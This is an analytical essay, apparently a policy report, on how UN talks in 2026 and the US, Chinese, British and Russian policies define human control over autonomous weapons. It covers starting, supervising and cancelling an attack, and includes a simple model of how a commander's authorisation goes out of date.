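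On the first question, the wording that the Chair offered at the final session implied that direct control would not always be necessary, because human beings would exercise control "directly or indirectly". The ICRC likewise told the session that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, and said that Switzerland, Ireland and France had made the same point. In its view, humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Canada said that they could do so before or during the attack, depending on the situation.

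Governments disagreed more about what should remain possible after activation. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the weapon, which came close to requiring that a person be able to stop it. Singapore objected that the proposal seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and cannot work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. That is a good argument against making a person approve every interception, but the proposal required only that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment. A ship's crew can keep the ability to shut down a gun without approving each burst of fire. Singapore's argument is also weak for a munition that circles for hours.

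Singapore and the United Kingdom wanted to tie human judgement to a weapon's "anticipated" effects. Article 57 supports this wording, since it concerns the harm that attackers expect, and nobody can predict harm perfectly. But a person can assess anticipated effects once, before activation, and then regard the task as finished. According to the ICRC, New Zealand worried about this and wanted compliance to carry through into action instead of ending when someone determines that an attack is lawful.

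### "Control and human judgement"

At that session, the Chair also changed the central phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer clearly described the control.

Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. It argued that people can exercise judgement without continuous supervision, through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom supported the change on the grounds that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. A programmed limit on the search area, for example, controls the weapon without further human action. The British delegate added that focusing on responsibility at one point could obscure the others.

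Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one, because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In a statement to the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended attaching "human" to both words.

The British description of how armies work is accurate, but using it as a legal standard could make supervision unnecessary. If a programmed search area counts as control and the commander's assessment at 06:00 counts as human judgement, an attack can satisfy both parts of the phrase even though nobody can intervene after that time. Bangladesh's delegate raised a similar concern, saying that human involvement should not become "merely remote or procedural" and that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options.

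The status of the measures was also disputed. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as a list that states must follow in full. The ICRC maintained that all of them are necessary and that they are already minimal, because they set no maximum area or duration. It pointed out that two of them, apparently including the deactivation clause, require only that users be able to do certain things. On this reading, an army would need to be able to switch off a weapon but would not necessarily have to do so.

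### The last two days

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch presented a revised draft. He had deleted a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. Under the December version of that paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland saw the draft as a "possible landing zone", but considered it the minimum and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that Belgium had cautioned the group in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

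According to Human Rights Watch, further cuts left the adopted report with no mention of design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. The organisation blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

Some of these deletions weaken human control more than they appear to. An operator can recall a munition only if it was designed to receive and obey the order, so a text that omits design leaves out the stage when engineers make intervention possible. Predictability matters most when nobody can intervene, because the commander must then foresee at activation everything the weapon might do.

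The adopted report still requires human involvement. A week after the adoption, In den Bosch summarised it for the committee preparing the Review Conference, in a meeting covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", specifies how people exercise them, and includes related measures. He also said that it requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, which preserves part of what the deleted terms covered. The headline summary in Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine article, says that phrases on human control and protection were dropped. That is too sweeping if it means the whole requirement, since Human Rights Watch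 also lists human control and judgement among the report's positive elements.

The adopted report probably does not fix the defects of the deactivation clause. During the last session, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" a weapon, and its later list of deletions does not include this ability, so the measure probably survived in some form. But neither the Chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's list of positive elements mentions a time limit, a duty to ensure that a human can stop the weapon, or a power to suspend an attack. The other changes probably made the problem worse. A timer can replace a human's ability to stop the weapon only to the extent that users can predict what the weapon will do before the timer expires, and the report no longer explicitly requires predictability.

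A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said it interpreted the references to control and human judgement as setting no standard beyond existing law and not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the paragraph on mission parameters does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters that a human has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. The Chair agreed to include the statement in the record.

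Türkiye's interpretation does not bind other states, and the rule it rejects is stricter than the one the ICRC had asked for. A government could accept the whole interpretation and still believe that someone must be able to stop a weapon at some point during an attack. But the interpretation also suits a government that wants no human role after activation, and the phrase "control and human judgement" is too general to rule that out.

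Austria told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below its expectations. Its delegate said that the text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to a text that had taken three years to write. Austria still called the common understanding "no minor feat" and wanted to use it as the basis for treaty negotiations.

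### Which weapons the requirement covers

The requirement for control applies to weapons that meet the definition in paragraph 25 of the adopted report, which *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and analyses. The paragraph defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch explained on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. A drone that can complete a strike alone is therefore covered even if its manufacturer or an army says that an operator normally approves each target.

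The definition is less clear about what people have to control. Earlier drafts, including that of June 2026, referred to "functionally integrated" components, but the adopted version covers components "operating together". The Chair considered the meaning unchanged. EJIL: Talk! questions this and describes a network in which one sensor detects a target, another confirms it and a third element strikes, with the roles changing with circumstances. In such a network, nobody could say in advance which devices make up the weapon. An operator ordered to deactivate the weapon would have to know whether that means the munition in the air, the software that assigns targets or the whole network. Switching off one sensor might achieve nothing if another took over.

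Paragraph 25 also treats separately a "specific group of targets", which according to the Chair means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon decides which objects within it to strike, the definition still applies. The distinction apparently exempts a weapon that can only pursue a group its users have already picked, even if it chooses among the vehicles in that group.

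Such an exemption makes sense at the start of an attack, because a person has decided what to strike, but less sense later. NATO's planners had chosen the Yugoslav convoy themselves and still had to cancel the attack. In such a case, the general law on cancelling attacks would apply to an exempt weapon, but the report's additional measures on human control would not.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

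The group recommended that the parties endorse its text at their Review Conference in Geneva and decide by consensus how to continue. By the time the report was adopted, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations. Human Rights Watch pointed out that 70 of them were parties to the Convention, a majority of its members.

The main dispute before the conference was over the goal and the deadline. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a new treaty attached to the Convention, in 2027. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested a longer schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold (2026) reports both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. He adds that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, which he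 saw as a sign of broad support for controls. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Under the consensus rule, these numbers could not decide the outcome. The conference opened on 16 November and ended on Saturday 21 November, a day late. It kept a two-year timetable like the one Schialer had suggested but did not decide what legal form the result would take. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the big arms producers that opposed binding rules, and says Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. JURIST attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to both the United States and Russia.

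Human rights groups were disappointed. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The outcome preserved a deadline and a forum that includes the main military powers. But Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the issues left over from the group's last week. The experts now have to return to those issues without knowing whether they are drafting law or guidance.

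That uncertainty affects how precise the wording on control can be. Some governments may accept a detailed rule on stopping an attack if it is only guidance, while others may see little value in negotiating a rule that nobody has to follow. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is an important means of ensuring compliance with the law, but that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide the specific forms and methods of control. Until the experts agree on more precise wording, states will in practice have that freedom, within the limits of existing law.

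## How national policies define human control

The main military powers had set out their ideas of human control well before the expert group adopted its text. Their documents are not equally binding. An American directive binds the US armed forces, while the British policy is a public statement of how the government intends to act. China and Russia explained their positions in working papers for the Geneva talks, and these papers do not bind their armed forces. The 2023 Political Declaration, an American initiative, consists of voluntary commitments on military AI. The same questions apply to all five documents: who has to decide to start an attack, what that person must know, whether anyone has to watch it, whether anyone can stop it and by when, and what happens if nobody can.

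### The American directive

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

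The central rule of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. The directive does not apply to mines, although they are the oldest and simplest autonomous weapons.

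The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision of the directive again left "appropriate levels" undefined. The Congressional Research Service (2026) interprets the directive as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. On this reading, the directive requires a human decision at the start of an attack but does not require anyone to be in the loop afterwards. It does not specify the decision-maker's rank.

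The directive is more detailed about what people must know, though all of that knowledge is about the weapon. Training must teach operators and commanders what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The controls must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take. A commander who sends twelve munitions to hunt for radars must understand how they search, but the design rules do not require any of the munitions to show what is beside a radar. The duty to find that out comes only from the directive's general reference to the law of war.

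### Supervised weapons and the duty to stop at a limit

The directive has a separate class for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Unlike the United Nations text, the directive specifies an event before which the intervention must happen. However, it does not define "unacceptable", and its wording allows some damage before anyone intervenes.

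The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even if it fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions imply that the weapon must remain stoppable when an enemy attacks its data link. A gun on a crewed ship can meet this standard with a switch on board, but a distant munition could probably meet it only by breaking off its attack automatically when it loses contact. This requirement is not explicit in the directive, which could also be read as requiring a way to deal with some failures but not all.

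No rule requires an autonomous weapon to belong to the supervised class, but its class mainly affects how the Pentagon approves it. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. Supervised weapons can skip this review if they strike only objects, not people, and are used for certain kinds of defense, such as protecting bases and crewed vehicles or ships from sudden or massed attacks, or protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. An unsupervised weapon for offensive use must go through the review, but it can pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but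 the rule on human judgement would still apply.

Another clause requires all weapons under the directive, supervised or not, to complete engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is the strictest rule in the text because it makes stopping the default. For example, a munition that drifts out of its search area may not attack a radar there without an operator's consent, and it must end the engagement if jamming prevents contact with the operator.

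This clause is weak because it relies on the weapon to detect that it has reached a limit. A clock and a navigation system are enough for limits on time and area, but a Harpy cannot detect that refugees have camped beside a radar. The directive classifies unacceptable civilian harm as an "unintended engagement", but a commander's intention to avoid such harm can stop the weapon only if someone has translated it into a condition that the weapon's sensors can detect. Otherwise a person has to intervene, and the directive does not clearly require that anyone be able to do so for unsupervised weapons.

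The nearest American policy comes to a general duty to keep weapons stoppable after launch is a rule that the controls must provide clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". The Pentagon can hardly mean that an operator must be able to switch off any weapon in flight, although the rule could be read that way, because it also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. That class expressly includes "fire and forget" missiles, which by their nature need no operator after launch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes American policy as requiring that commanders and operators remain able to intervene in a weapon's functions and override them when necessary. This is true of the supervised class, but the policy does not require as much for other weapons.

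The 2023 version also has no equivalent of the 2012 lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons. This may have little practical effect, because a weapon designed to find its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and so generally needs the senior review. But the officials conducting that review no longer have a specific lost-link rule to apply.

### When a chosen target changes

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review because an operator selects their targets. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon choose which of them to attack. The 2023 text clarifies that a type of target, such as one model of tank, is not a specific target group, so a munition programmed to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous.

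Just Security describes a case that this definition does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones could search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, but it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers them. If it does, the choice of one visible group allows the drones to hunt for tanks across an area, even though the weapon never had to undergo the review for autonomous weapons. The clause on limits might require the drones to stop or request the operator's input, because they could no longer complete the engagement as the operator intended, but only if their designers had treated the break-up of the formation as a limit.

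CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials apply the definition to the drone or munition and overlook the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. It recommends that the directive cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would affect how attacks are stopped as well as how they start, because an override on each munition is of limited use if nobody can remove the target from the software's list.

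Two American documents from 2026 point towards more supervision. The White House memorandum requires AI systems in national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Applied to weapons, this would mean someone has to be able to watch and intervene. But the memorandum is also meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and it leaves the Pentagon to decide how the definition affects the directive.

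The other document is a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It will not be binding unless Congress passes it and the president signs it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require weapons to allow supervision by human operators, give those operators adequate monitoring data, and include methods of intervention or termination. Weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. These provisions would settle several points that the directive leaves open, although the reported terms set no deadline for an intervention. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its members evidently did not think supervision would make autonomous weapons useless.

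### China's five marks

China's 2022 working paper for the expert group divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable ones. The weapon is lethal. It is autonomous, carrying out its whole task without human intervention or control. Nobody can terminate its operation once it has started. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions, situation or target. It also evolves, learning from its surroundings and extending its capabilities beyond what humans expect.

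The third of the five marks of an unacceptable weapon, that nobody can stop it, bears directly on cancelling an attack. Its effect depends on how many of the marks a weapon must have to be unacceptable. If one were enough, lethality alone would rule out almost every weapon an army owns. The list therefore makes sense only if a weapon must have several of the marks, and the most natural reading is that it must have all five. On that reading, a weapon that nobody can stop does not count as unacceptable if it lacks any of the other four.

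A Harpy working alone falls outside the definition because it has only three of the five characteristics. It is lethal, it hunts without human involvement after launch, and nobody can recall it. But it attacks only sources of radar signals on chosen frequencies, so it does not kill regardless of target, and it does not learn. A manufacturer could also remove the third characteristic, the impossibility of termination, from a more advanced weapon by adding an off switch, since the paper does not specify how quickly termination has to work. The fourth, killing regardless of target, would alone exclude nearly every weapon, because an army gains little from a weapon that attacks whatever it meets, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

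The definition of acceptable weapons is far more demanding. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. No other policy discussed here provides for suspension as clearly or requires that it be possible throughout an attack. Taken literally, the standard may be too strict, since a munition in the last second of its dive cannot turn away.

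The Harpy working alone falls into the wide gap between the two definitions. It lacks two of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's support for a ban on unacceptable weapons is therefore little guide to how it would treat the weapons that armies are most likely to buy. The paper also does not specify who must start an attack or whether "always under human control" requires anyone to watch it.

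### The British and Russian positions

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise a weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating parameters. A commander might therefore satisfy the policy by choosing the area, period and target profile for a group of loitering munitions, even if nobody watches them afterwards.

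The ministry defends this choice with the example of a ship under hypersonic missile attack, where defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. It argues that requiring real-time supervision in such cases could needlessly restrict the weapon's performance. Like Singapore's air-defence argument in Geneva, the example has little relevance to a munition that searches for hours. The policy also does not specify which contexts would make supervision necessary.

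The British policy's general principles require the people concerned to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. They also require the ministry to define clearly how humans exercise control throughout a system's life, so someone has to work out the means of control for each weapon. But those means need not include a way to stop an attack, and the policy sets no deadline for stopping one and no rule for what happens if the communications link is lost.

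The United Kingdom says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but it has no operational definition of the term. Its 2017 military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent, which no weapon then in service could do. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition, but the government declined, so people outside the Ministry of Defence cannot tell which weapons the promise excludes.

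Russia's working papers for the expert group leave the forms and methods of human control to each state, but mention limits on targets, duration and area as possible methods. They are more definite about stopping an attack, for which the control system should allow "a human operator or an upper-level control system" to change the weapon's mode of operation, including by deactivating it partly or completely. This provides for intervention after activation, which the British policy does not. However, the word "or" allows another machine to intervene, so a network that reassigns or shuts down its own drones could meet the condition without any person taking part. The papers also set no deadline for a shutdown to take effect.

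Russia's definition of autonomous weapons is also narrow. It covers fully autonomous unmanned equipment "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. A loitering munition is both an aircraft and a warhead, so Russia could classify it as ordnance and exclude it from the definition. That might exempt the V2U, a Russian munition that can reportedly find and strike targets on its own.

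### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, including the United Kingdom but not China or Russia. Its guidance on the start of an attack is that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and make judgements that fit the context. Under the declaration, senior officials should also oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems.

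The provision on stopping a system became weaker between the two versions. Under the February version, states were to design military AI so that it had "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This wording matches one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Department of Defense directive reproduces. Under the November version, states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failures, such as the ability to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, and disengaging or deactivating the system is only an example of such a response. A state could therefore comply by using a different safeguard, even if it had no means of switching the weapon off.

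Both versions also tie deactivation to unintended behaviour. That covers a weapon that malfunctions or wanders off course, but there are many other reasons to cancel an attack. When NATO's planners suspended the attack on the Yugoslav convoy, the aircraft were working properly, but the planners had begun to doubt the target. A munition that dives at the radar it was built to find is also behaving as intended, even if a family has just moved in next door. The Declaration separately affirms that military AI must comply with international law, so the duty to cancel still applies, but the deactivation clause does not ensure that anyone has the means to cancel.

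### What the policies leave blank

The table compares the policies at each of the four points of intervention. "Blank" means the policy has no specific provision for that point beyond its general reference to the law of war.

| Policy | Start | Let continue | Suspend | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, all autonomous weapons | Appropriate human judgement and care | Weapon stops or asks an operator if it cannot keep to its limits | Only while the weapon waits for that operator's input | Weapon ends the engagement at its limits; procedures to deactivate functions, with no deadline |
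| US directive, supervised class | As above | Operator able to intervene | Blank | Operator able to end engagements before unacceptable damage |
| China, 2022 | Blank | Acceptable weapons always under human control, form unspecified | Acceptable weapons: by humans at any time | Impossibility of termination is one of five marks of an unacceptable weapon |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Human involvement, possibly through operating parameters | Real-time supervision possible but not always required | Blank | Blank |
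| Russia | Form of control left to each state | Form of control left to each state | Change of mode by an operator or a higher-level system | Deactivation by an operator or a higher-level system, with no deadline |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Trained users make judgements that fit the context | Blank | Disengagement, as an example, after unintended behaviour | Deactivation, as an example, after unintended behaviour |

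Governments defend not specifying how much human control is required mainly by arguing that weapons and settings differ. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates argue that the right amount of human judgement varies with the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A defence against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a city. The delegates add that fixed standards would put armed forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them.

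This is a sound argument against a single number, such as one time limit for stopping every weapon, but a policy should still require an answer for each weapon. The American directive sets no figure for time or area, yet it already requires every weapon to keep to limits on both that match its users' intentions. The Pentagon could similarly require a record, for each weapon, of who watches it, the last moment they can stop it, and what it does if they lose contact.

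An army may have good reason to keep such a record secret. If an enemy knew that a munition abandons its attack when it loses its link, the enemy would have more reason to jam it. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the answers, but a government could still publish a rule requiring its forces to have them. The argument that circumstances vary too much for a general rule is weakest for lost links. Any weapon that depends on a data link can lose it, whether over a city or at sea, and none of these policies contains a general rule for what the weapon must do next.

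## Starting an attack

Governments disagree about supervision and recall, but every attack with an autonomous weapon includes at least one human decision, which is to activate it. For a Harpy working alone, that decision is also the last. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that the most crucial problem in defining meaningful human control is settling which powers belong to the operator alone. They link this problem to what the Estonian and Finnish delegations called "the final interaction" between a human and a weapon before the weapon delivers force. If nobody can contact the weapon after activation, human control over its strikes depends entirely on what people knew and decided beforehand.

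### What the commander decides

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon can set a target profile, an area, a period and a maximum number of engagements. The exact object, time and place of each strike depend on the weapon's sensors, as Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) notes. In the example of the twelve loitering munitions, the commander chooses certain radar frequencies, an area of 400 square kilometres, the hours from 06:00 to noon and a maximum of twelve strikes, but does not decide that one of the munitions will hit a radar behind a petrol station at 09:30.

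The target profile determines which objects can trigger a strike. According to the ICRC, a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Engineers usually build the profile long before the attack, so the commander may only be able to choose one from a list. Even an excellent profile can't be used to tell who is near the target.

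The area in which the weapon may operate determines which people it could endanger and whether the commander's staff can survey the ground beforehand. The period for which it may operate determines how much can change after the survey. Because these two limits multiply, a weapon with twice the area and twice the time will encounter about four times as many arriving civilians, if they arrive at a steady rate everywhere. The limit on engagements caps the total damage, and once the weapon reaches it, someone must decide again.

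Enemy interference can make a limit on the search area ineffective. If an enemy feeds a munition false satellite signals, it may search a town outside its permitted area while its navigation system shows it inside.

### What the commander needs to know

The commander needs to understand how the weapon recognises targets and how it can fail. According to the ICRC, this includes knowing what sensors the weapon uses, how its target profile is defined, how it might malfunction, and how weather, darkness, tampering and enemy deception affect it. The ICRC notes that users of guided bombs already need similar knowledge, for example that smoke can interfere with laser guidance. In its view, activating a weapon without knowing which other objects could trigger a strike is an indiscriminate attack, comparable to firing blind. Before sending a Harpy, a commander would therefore have to find out whether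 any airport or harbour radar in the area transmits on the programmed frequencies.

Users cannot answer such questions from test results alone, because the number of mistakes also depends on what is in the area. Suppose that a weapon correctly recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for tanks. In an area with ten tanks and ten lorries, it would on average match 9.5 tanks and 0.1 lorries. With 1,000 lorries in the same area, it would match 9.5 tanks and ten lorries, so more than half of its matches would be wrong. This hypothetical example shows why Article 36 wants users to understand both the weapon and the place where they are using it. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate said during the final session of the UN talks that a system has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement about its use.

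Whoever starts an attack needs current, specific knowledge of the area. In a scenario in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, a campaign planner has authorised autonomous strikes in remote areas, and a strike kills six noncombatants. Knowing that an area is remote does not establish that nobody is there. The ICRC proposes a stricter condition, that these weapons be used only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. A commander needs recent information to meet that condition, and will rarely be able to meet it in a city.

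The commander must then judge the civilian harm from all the strikes that may follow. The average harm per strike would be misleading. Suppose that eleven of the twelve radars stand in open country, where the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.1 per strike, and the twelfth is in a village, where it is ten. The average is below one death per strike, which a commander might accept for a radar, but the strike in the village could still be excessive. Because the ICRC asks the commander to ensure that every possible strike is lawful, the worst place in which the weapon could find a target matters more than the typical one. In this example, the commander could remove most of the expected harm by excluding the village from the search area, which would leave perhaps one radar unattacked.

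The judgement also has to cover indirect harm, such as the loss of electricity at a hospital after a strike damages a nearby power station. According to the ICRC, such effects count however distant or delayed they are, provided they are reasonably foreseeable. Staff planning a strike on one known site can trace its connections to the surrounding infrastructure. For a weapon that might strike anywhere in 400 square kilometres, they would have to trace those connections for every site where a target might appear.

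### How an authorisation ages

All this knowledge describes the area at a particular time and becomes less reliable as the attack continues. In a simple model, relevant changes, such as civilians entering the area, occur at random at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that none has occurred after *T* hours is then exp(−*rT*). The table gives this chance for a busy area, which averages one relevant change every two hours (*r* = 0.5), and for a quiet one, which averages one every four days.

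| Time since the last check of the area | Busy area: no change yet | Quiet area: no change yet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 61% | 99% |
| 2 hours | 37% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 5% | 94% |
| 9 hours | 1% | 91% |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for the example. But the comparison suggests that a nine-hour Harpy flight could be reasonable over an empty desert and reckless over a district full of traffic, so a weapon's endurance is a poor guide to how long its authorisation should last.

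The time in the formula starts at the last check of the area, which may be well before activation. If a drone photographed the busy area at 04:00 and the crew launched the munitions at 06:00, the chance that the photographs were still accurate at launch would be 37 per cent, even if a commander had signed the approval at 05:55.

The model assumes that changes are independent, which is rarely true in war. One family on the road is often followed by hundreds, and the first explosion may cause people to flee towards the next target. The model also ignores predictable changes. If a market opens at 08:00, an authorisation for the surrounding streets should end before then, even if the formula allows longer. The model treats all changes alike, although a farmer crossing a field has no bearing on a strike five kilometres away, and people who enter an area may leave again. It covers changes in the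 target, such as a requisitioned lorry returning to civilian use, only if the user counts them in *r*. It also assumes that the original assessment was correct.

Despite these gaps, a commander can use the formula to choose an expiry, the time after which the weapon may not begin another engagement without a new human decision. For at least a 90 per cent chance that nothing relevant has changed, the authorisation can last up to 0.105/*r* hours, or about 13 minutes in the busy area and about ten hours in the quiet one. The law sets no such percentage, and a commander should accept less risk if the likely change is a column of refugees than if it is a single parked car.

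A new decision helps only if it uses new information. If an officer extends the attack every half-hour without looking at the area, the chance that nothing there has changed after six hours is 5 per cent, the same as if the officer had made a single decision at 06:00. If the officer receives a complete, current picture every half-hour, the chance that nothing has changed since the latest one is always at least 78 per cent. Renewal requires a way to observe the area, such as a second aircraft, and either a link to the weapon or an expiry that stops it by default. The weapon must not extend the period by itself. The rule on mission parameters in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would probably prevent it from doing so.

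Existing law does not specify how long an assessment remains valid. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treated this as an open question, along with how far in advance users may make the assessment and whether they must keep it current after activation. The question of how long an assessment remains valid was apparently still open when Sari wrote.

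### The F-16 pilot who never sees the target

Armed forces might reply that people often know very little about the target when they release ordinary weapons. The bad-weather mission that Jensen cites is an example. Merel Ekelhof described it in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's blog that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners.

In Ekelhof's example, an F-16 flies at night, through heavy rain and under thick cloud, to bomb a military compound. It carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite navigation to steer themselves to programmed coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons and a weather forecast. The package also estimates that the risk to civilians is low if the pilot follows certain precautions. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and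 a commander have already examined and approved the target.

The pilot's main task is to fly to the zone from which the bombs can reach the compound. Weather hides the compound, so the pilot relies on the staff's earlier checks and the aircraft's systems to identify it. Tracking it is a formality because it does not move. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking the tactical command again. The bomb's computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb completes the attack without further input. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or assesses whether the attack is lawful. Afterwards, the pilot may be able to report only that the bombs hit, and others have to find out what the bombs destroyed.

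Ekelhof finds arguments on both sides of whether this pilot has meaningful control. Article 36 has said that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates to do so, without awareness of the situation, is not enough. But the pilot does anticipate the effect of a particular weapon on a known target. Ekelhof thinks the question is badly framed, because control in modern armed forces is distributed among many people at different stages, and that it is better to ask whether the organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions.

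NATO's procedures support this description. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) explains that NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets before the military planning cycle begins. Staff then develop, check and rank individual targets before matching weapons to them. She cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. An article in Just Security similarly argues that a pilot who fires at an enemy fighter beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on information from others.

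The case study refutes the idea that control requires the person who releases the weapon to see the target, but it does not show that the target can go unexamined. In the F-16 mission, the pilot could rely on other people because they had studied this particular compound, estimated the harm from bombing it and chosen where the bombs should land. If the order had been to bomb any compound of a certain type within 400 square kilometres, there would have been no such work to rely on, and part of the decision would have been left unmade rather than distributed among twenty people.

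Ekelhof also describes missions that are more like an autonomous attack. For targets that turn up during a flight, the briefing may contain little more than the coordinates of an area to patrol, and the pilot may not learn the type of target. But someone still gives the pilot a specific target before the strike.

### A decision or only a permission

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that in many situations armed forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks by themselves, as long as the state follows steps like NATO's and humans decide when and how to use the weapon, given the conditions at the time. On this view, humans decide on the attack when they choose the weapon's limits, so activating it is already human control.

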